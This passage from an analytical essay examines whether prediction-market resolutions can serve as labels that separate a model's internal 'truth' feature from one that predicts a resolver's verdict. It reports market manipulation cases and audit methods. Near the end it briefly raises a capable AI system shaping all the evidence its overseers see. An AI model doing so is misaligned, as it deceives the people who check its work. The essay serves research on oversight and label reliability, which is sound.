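(t − r)²

Squaring makes small gaps negligible. If each of the 2,000 questions has a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, the disadvantage is at most 0.0001 per question, or 0.2 over the whole set. If the same 20 expected errors all fall on 20 questions where the model can predict them with certainty, the disadvantage is up to 1 on each, or 20 in total, which is 100 times as much.

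The method of comparison also affects how well the verdict feature must predict resolver errors to outscore the truth feature. Suppose the model can identify 50 events that certainly happened but that the resolver has a 40% chance of missing, which again gives 20 expected errors. If the features give only Yes-or-No predictions, both predict Yes on all 50, because a Yes ruling is still more likely than not, and they score the same. If they give probabilities, the truth feature gives 100% and the verdict feature gives 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.40 and 0.24 per question, so the verdict feature has an 8-point advantage over the 50 questions. Counting Yes-or-No matches is therefore safer here, although it discards information that would help with other comparisons.

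### Evidence on whether errors are predictable

The most publicized errors would have been hard to predict before the event. Yes shares in the Strategy contract traded at about 80 cents until Polymarket posted its note, so traders had mostly failed to foresee the ruling. The ruling on Ukraine's mineral deal seems to have depended on how one large token holder voted. Errors like these are close to random with respect to a feature recorded weeks earlier.

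Language models' errors follow more of a pattern. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes in detail four errors that models made when resolving questions independently. In all four, Kalshi ruled Yes and all three models answered No. Besides the questions about Glen Powell and Medicaid, one was about whether the S&P 500 index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of that year. The ten sources contained only old forecasts, and the models took the lack of any report that the index had crossed that level as evidence that it had not.

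The fourth question was whether the word "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. One model treated "Star" as a performer's name, and the others reported not finding the word in sources that covered the lyrics at length. Kota chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show what proportion of errors run from Yes to No.

Even a steady lean towards No gives a verdict feature only a modest advantage. Suppose a resolver misses one real event in ten, whatever the subject, and never records an event that did not happen. The chance of a Yes ruling is then 0.9 times the chance of the event. If both features answer Yes or No, they disagree only when the chance of the event is between 50% and about 56%. If they give probabilities instead, the truth feature's expected Brier score is worse by at most 0.01 on any question. The verdict feature gains much more if the misses are concentrated in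 a few types of question that the model can recognise, such as those about secret talks.

Two published results suggest that models have not gained much from sharing or learning a resolver's mistakes. In *Future-as-Label*, training on Gemini's verdicts improved the model's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 new questions from the same process, and from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus, whose staff had resolved them. If the model had mainly learned Gemini's habits, the improvement should have been larger on the questions that Gemini resolved. However, Metaculus questions differ in other ways, and Turtel and colleagues suggest that they often concern events with more news coverage.

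The other result comes from Bosse and colleagues, who used Gemini 3 Pro both as their main resolver and as one of the forecasters. It had the best Brier score, 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. Gemini's score might have benefited because its forecasts shared the resolver's mistakes. But if 2% of verdicts were wrong, Gemini would have needed to beat GPT-5 by an average of 0.75 on those questions to explain the whole gap. The two models would have had to give almost opposite forecasts on nearly all of them. At a 5% error rate, Gemini would still have needed an average margin of 0.3. Most of the gap probably reflects better forecasting.

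Both results concern a model's written forecasts over a whole set of questions. A verdict feature could still outperform a truth feature in a close comparison, since a handful of labels may be enough to decide which does better.

### Whether annulment and disputes remove the errors

Another reply is that platforms already annul bad questions. Annulment helps when the resolver recognises that a question is unclear, but a resolver that is confidently mistaken has no reason to annul it, as when Bosse and colleagues' agents accepted sources that the criteria did not allow.

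Discarding low-confidence answers, as Turtel and colleagues did, has the same limit. It keeps any errors that the resolver makes confidently because of its usual way of reading evidence, and a verdict feature has the best chance of predicting these errors.

Dropping disputed questions removes errors that somebody noticed and thought worth challenging. Disputes are rare, so this loses few questions but also can't remove many errors. At the published rates of 0.2% to 1%, an ordinary set of 2,000 Polymarket questions would contain between 4 and 20 disputes. Even with 20 disputes, removing 12 wrong verdicts, as in the invented example, would require 12 of them to be about answers that ended up wrong.

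Most disputed questions probably have correct labels, because many disputes are only about whether an answer came too early. Wen and colleagues found that sports made up 31.5% of the disputed events on Polymarket, more than politics (20.4%) or cryptocurrency (16.7%). Sports results are usually easy to verify once they are official. A researcher who drops disputed questions will therefore lose many correct labels for each wrong one removed.

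Dropping disputed questions may also leave the more predictable errors in place. When UMA's voters follow a late clarification or a large holder, people usually notice and complain, so the question is likely to have a dispute on record and be dropped. A mistaken No on a secret telephone call would be kept, because nobody outside the two governments knows that the call took place, and so nobody disputes the resolution. In the general condition, w could therefore fall a good deal while a barely changed.

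This would matter less if researchers could identify the troublesome questions beforehand, but models given only the criteria and timestamps predicted disputes poorly. Readers also can't detect a secret judgment call from a question's wording, because it involves no fault in the wording that they could find.

### Questions with no true answer

Vague questions can distort the comparison between the two features. If there was no fact about whether Zelenskyy's outfit was a suit, the truth feature cannot have been wrong about it, and the verdict cannot have been false. But the researcher's procedure still labels the question No and counts each feature as matching or missing that label.

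Suppose the 2,000 invented questions include 30 more that are vague in this way, each with a verdict that past rulings make predictable. These questions have no true answer, so the truth feature's answers are arbitrary and match about 15 of the labels, while the verdict feature matches all 30. The truth feature's 15 extra misses are nearly as many as the 20 caused by wrong verdicts, though no resolver made a mistake on these questions. Forcing a Yes or No answer makes this worse, but a truth feature that answered 50% would also score worse than a verdict feature that expected No.

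The reply gives a good reason to leave vague questions out, and some researchers have done this. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests betting strategies for language models, excluded a Kalshi contract on how AI models ranked. Public rankings can disagree on a given day, and the rules did not settle which one counted, so the outcome depended on the operator's choice of source rather than on a fact that outsiders could check. The researchers noticed the problem in the contract's rules before the outcome.

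Other gaps, like the one in "suit", show up only after the event. A researcher can then remove the questions that turned out to be vague, but must judge which outcomes were clear, and that judgment can be as open to dispute as the resolver's.

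## Labels that depend less on the resolver's judgment

The simplest way to limit the resolver's influence is to write questions that require less judgment, such as those settled by a published number. If a Polymarket contract settles on the price of bitcoin at noon, nobody has to make judgments such as what counts as a suit or whether a truce covers Hezbollah. The outcome also doesn't depend on a vote that large token holders could sway or on news articles that a language model could misread.

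Liu and colleagues rate data feeds low on generality because feeds cover only some subjects. No feed reports whether two governments have reached a peace deal, for example. Even where a feed exists, people with money at stake can sometimes move the quantity it measures or interfere with the measurement.

### Pushing a price across the line

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Chainlink, a price oracle, supplies both prices. Several data firms each average the price across many exchanges, independent operators take the median of those averages, and Chainlink publishes the median of the operators' figures. The contract resolves without anyone having to interpret the outcome, and the result doesn't depend on any one exchange's price.

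Traders still seem to have moved the result, by trading bitcoin itself in the closing seconds. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) measured net order flow, the gap between purchases and sales, on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%. In windows that were nearly even just before the close, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, as expected if the trades weren't based on news.

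Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual late flow, about 1,600 of them. In normal windows, a side that traders gave a 90% to 100% chance lost 1% of the time. In the unusual windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late flow went against it. Some of that difference would exist without manipulation, because any large late order can move the price across the line.

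The effects of a rule change are better evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket stopped using a single price at the close and soon began settling on the average over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds now moves the result only a sixth as much. The unusual late flow largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues had identified 921 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $7.4 million on the suspect windows in the 79 days before the switch and $8,000 in an equal period afterwards. The researchers had chosen the wallets for their earlier profits, so some decline was likely, but hardly one that large. A longer window also helps. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, late flow rose by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

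When somebody has paid to push up the price that decides a question, the verdict is still true because that price was higher at the close, so a truth feature and a verdict feature should agree. The label is misleading only if a researcher shortens it to "Bitcoin rose in those five minutes" and leaves out which price decided the question. The shortened label can be wrong even without manipulation, since Binance's price gave the same result as the official one only about 85% of the time.

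### A war map and a thermometer

Interfering with the measurement does produce false labels. One Polymarket contract was about whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November 2025. According to Struct's copy of the criteria, it would resolve Yes if the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, shaded any part of a certain road junction red on its online map by the deadline. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a Russian advance, which was removed after the contract resolved.

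In a statement two days later, ISW (2025) confirmed the alteration, calling it an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" that was not part of its assessment. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* adds that Ukraine was still fighting for the town, that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website, and that a source indicated he had been fired. Nobody has publicly established the motive, and the edit's link to the betting is inferred from its timing.

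Sources disagree about the timing. 404 Media places the advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which is early morning in Washington, while ISW dates the edit to the following night. If the edit came after midnight in Washington, it also missed the contract's deadline.

The criteria excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", so the Yes verdict was probably wrong under the criteria as well as false about the town. But to apply that clause, the resolver had to recognise the error in time, and ISW's statement came after the payout. Polymarket users are also suspicious of an earlier ISW map that showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk when rival maps did not. No one has confirmed their suspicion, and front lines are hard to locate.

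The second case is Polymarket's contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris, which used a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the station's reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, following a similar jump on 6 April, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a $21,398 profit from a $119 bet on the 15 April jump, and that an analytics firm found no other station in the area had recorded it.

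Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police about sensor tampering. The cause was still unconfirmed in late April, though weather enthusiasts suggested a battery-powered hairdryer (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, 2026, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport on 19 April. It made no announcement and did not reverse the payouts, according to the Greek daily ΤΑ ΝΕΑ (*Polymarket*, 2026).

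If somebody did heat the sensor, the verdicts were correct under the criteria, which relied on the recorded maximum, but wrong about the weather. The attack would have needed only a small bet and a source of heat, whereas the group in the invented airport contract had to gather a majority of votes.

A single moment could decide each of the three contracts. The bitcoin contract used one price at the close, the Myrnohrad contract counted any red shading before the deadline, and the Paris contracts used the day's highest reading. Averages are much harder to distort. An extra 5°C for 12 minutes would raise a day's mean temperature by only about 0.04°C. ISW now marks its map as provisional while staff are editing it, so a contract could also require the finished version.

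Tampering may have little effect on which feature a researcher chooses, because neither feature could predict weeks earlier that someone would heat a thermometer. A more serious limitation is that the truth feature and the verdict feature both match the label when the source works properly. Labels from price feeds can still help a researcher identify a current-belief feature, but not choose between the truth and verdict features.

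### Checking verdicts by hand

A person can instead resolve some of the questions again. An expert needed 13 minutes per question for Bosse and colleagues, and at that rate a random sample of 100 would take nearly 22 hours.

Such a sample shows roughly how often the resolver is wrong, but it does little to correct the choice of feature. If 20 verdicts in a set of 2,000 are wrong, as in the earlier invented example, a sample of 100 will contain one of them on average and none about 36% of the time. Correcting that one label would still leave the verdict feature far ahead.

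Checking the questions on which the two features disagree is more efficient. In the ideal version of that example there are 20, which would take a little over four hours to check. If the features also disagreed on 100 other questions, it would take 26 hours. The auditor should not see the recorded verdict or either feature's answer, since these could sway a close call. Because the questions were not chosen at random, the auditor could not estimate the overall error rate from the results, so a careful project would need both kinds of audit.

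For each item, an auditor should also determine separately what happened and what the criteria required. Bosse and colleagues' expert resolved the questions as a forecasting platform would, which tests whether the verdicts were correct. An auditor who followed Polymarket's note on the Strategy contract could confirm the No resolution while knowing that the company had sold bitcoin.

Audits should catch most errors that a careful reader of the public record could see, such as relying on a search extract from a source the criteria did not allow. Where the required data are missing, as in the three questions the expert annulled, an audit can show that a label was unjustified but cannot supply a better one. An auditor who reads the same newspapers as the resolver will also miss a secret meeting, and this is the kind of error a verdict feature is best suited to predicting.

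### Dating an event by its first report

Some verdicts depend on when somebody proposed an answer or how long a dispute lasted. A researcher can avoid this by working out when the event became public and comparing that time with the deadline. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) did this for Polymarket's contracts on geopolitical conflicts.

Fan and colleagues dated each event by the first report on the Web that met the contract's rule. A language model agent searched for that report twice, independently, and had to return the page and the time shown on it. If the two searches disagreed, a third received both answers and decided between them. The researchers also checked the times of the first 200 events by hand. The two searches agreed to within five minutes only about half the time. The researchers excluded 47 of the 256 events because the times still differed by more than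 six hours or conflicted with the market, and one more exclusion left 208.

The date of one event can supply labels for many contracts. A week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, 25 contracts with different deadlines were open. The date of the strike resolves 7 of them as No and 18 as Yes. Across the dated events, labels assigned this way matched Polymarket's resolutions on 345 of 351 contracts.

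That 98% agreement is weak evidence of how often verdicts are wrong, because the selection removed many of the cases that could have shown an error. Fan and colleagues started from events behind contracts that had resolved Yes, so an event that the resolver missed could not enter the set. They also rejected any date that fell after the contract had resolved. The market on Ukraine's mineral deal paid out on Yes about a month before the two governments signed, so this check would have excluded it. The method suited their purpose of measuring how early prices move. To look for wrong verdicts, a researcher would have to include contracts that resolved No, hide the verdict from the agent and keep the conflicting cases for inspection.

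The label can also depend on which date is used. The first report of Strategy's sale came on 1 June, so dating by first report gives No for the May contract, the same answer as the disputed verdict. Fan and colleagues also ask the agent for the date of the event itself, if a source states it, and that date gives Yes. A researcher who wants labels for a truth feature should use the event date to decide the label, and the date of the first report to make sure that the answer could not have been in the tested model's training data. The date of the ruling is unsuitable for this check, because training data that end between the report and the ruling may already contain the answer.

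The collection has many surprising events, which can reveal whether a feature tracks current belief. One day before the first report, traders gave a probability below 50% to 84 of the 193 events with a contract then trading. But all 193 events happened, so a feature that always gives Yes would match every label. The researcher would need to add cases where the deadline passed without the event happening.

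Traders can pressure the journalists who write first reports. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who says Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes near Jerusalem. A search for reports will also miss events that nobody reported.

### A second review of disputed votes

Liu and colleagues propose a second tier of reviewers for markets that token holders decide by vote. Voters' tokens would stay locked for a period after the ruling, provisionally 48 hours, during which anyone could post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that voters backed an objectively incorrect answer, those voters would lose the tokens behind their votes, and the money would compensate the traders they harmed.

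The system would accept a market only if enough tokens backed the vote. If a false ruling could earn somebody g dollars, and controlling the vote takes 65% of the committed tokens, the voters must commit tokens worth at least

g / 0.65

For a possible gain of $650,000 that is $1 million. An attacker would then have to risk $650,000 to win the same amount.

To give voters a reason to read the evidence, each disputed market would also offer a reward that they share in proportion to their tokens. Liu and colleagues simulated the reward needed, using records of disputed Polymarket markets and UMA voters' holdings. Excluding the 24 markets that the available tokens could not secure, a reward of about $20 was enough for 99% of markets if checking the evidence cost a voter 20 cents on average, $120 if it cost $1, and $480 if it cost $4. The $4 figure represents 20 minutes of work at $12 an hour.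 At that rate, the 13 minutes that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed would cost $2.60, though an expert would presumably charge more. Even $480 is less than the usual $750 bond that the losing side of a dispute forfeits.

These figures concern cost, and the simulated voters did not judge real evidence. The model assumes that every disputed market has a correct answer, that any voter who checks learns it, that somebody appeals every manipulated ruling, and that the reviewer decides the appeal correctly. The rewards are also low partly because the method can often recruit just one or a few large voters, so fewer people may look at the evidence.

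A review of this kind would make bought verdicts rarer and might have deterred the wrong Yes on the mineral deal. It would not cover errors that nobody disputed. Liu and colleagues also exclude ambiguous markets, because a reviewer cannot fairly punish voters when no right answer exists. The review would not reverse a final ruling, so the database would still contain the wrong verdict and a researcher would have to take the label from the reviewer's finding.

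### Verdicts that later evidence contradicts

The most informative question for choosing between the two features is one that the resolver got wrong because decisive evidence came out only later. In the invented telephone call example, the truth feature gave the call a 90% chance of having happened, while the verdict feature gave a Yes ruling a 9% chance. If the resolver finds no report and rules No, but an archive releases a transcript of the call ten years later, the right answer is then known to be Yes, the opposite of the ruling the verdict feature predicted.

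To collect such questions, a researcher would search for rulings that were later reversed or contradicted. Metaculus sometimes revises a resolution, a platform may refund traders, and a named source may withdraw its data, as ISW did. For each case the researcher would record the original verdict, the evidence the resolver had, the later evidence and the date it became public. The Strategy contract would not qualify, because the voters had the company's filing and disagreed about the rule.

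A wrong verdict helps distinguish a verdict feature from a truth feature only if the model could have both predicted the verdict and judged the event correctly. The Myrnohrad case fails the first condition if the researcher records the features before the event, because neither feature would have predicted a rogue edit. But the researcher could also give the model the evidence that reached the resolver, such as the altered map and the absence of any other report of an advance, and record the features then. The verdict feature should indicate Yes, and the truth feature should indicate more doubt. This setup closely resembles the tampered camera in the diamond vault, so it is better practice than an ordinary forecast for questions that people cannot check.

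Such a set would be small. Markets rarely reverse a ruling, and Rahman and colleagues' formal definition of a prediction market requires that an outcome never change after the market resolves. Corrections are therefore scattered among news reports, lawsuits and statements by sources. If later evidence exposed four of the 20 wrong verdicts in the invented example, a feature that guessed at random would match all four one time in 16. The model under test must also predate the correction, which might otherwise be in its training data. If the correction comes from an archive that opens years later, that model may be obsolete by then.

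The errors that come to light are also unrepresentative. People exposed the Paris readings because bettors had lost money, amateur meteorologists were watching, and nearby stations gave different readings. The head of a weather firm noticed quickly because he monitors that station for insurance contracts. A resolver who misses the same kind of secret meeting every year leaves no such evidence. A set of corrected verdicts would therefore contain many based on tampered sources and few of the regular, unnoticed mistakes that give a verdict feature its advantage.

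### Whether the regress of judges ends

A researcher who corrects a label takes on the resolver's role, because they must judge whether the evidence is good enough to overturn it. In the Paris case, the claim that the air never reached 22°C rests on other stations' readings and on meteorologists who found the jump hard to explain naturally, and the police had not announced a cause. In the Myrnohrad case, ISW's statement shows that the shading was not its assessment, but the researcher still needs other reports to conclude that Russia did not hold the junction.

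Corrected labels are evidence against a feature that predicts the first resolver's conclusion, but they can't rule out one that predicts what a better-informed reviewer would conclude, because that feature matches all of them. Adding a third reviewer to check the second would create the same problem again. For questions about the outside world, more reviewers can't remove it, because every label is somebody's conclusion from evidence. Like Hart's scorer, the last reviewer makes the final decision but can still be wrong.

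Further review is still worthwhile when it draws on a different kind of evidence. A second person reading the same news articles adds little, but a neighbouring thermometer or a released transcript can expose an error that every reader of those articles would share. Reviewers can reasonably stop when nobody can name a plausible way for all the evidence to be wrong, and they reach that point on many questions. It is hardest to reach on the questions that matter most in alignment, where a capable system might have shaped all the evidence.

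The regress ends when the researcher creates the fact herself. She could toss a coin, lock it in a box and give a resolver a forged record of the result. She would then know both the truth and the resolver's verdict without relying on a later judge, and she could make as many such cases as she liked. But these would no longer be forecasts about the world, and a feature that separates truth from verdict in a staged experiment might not do so on real questions.
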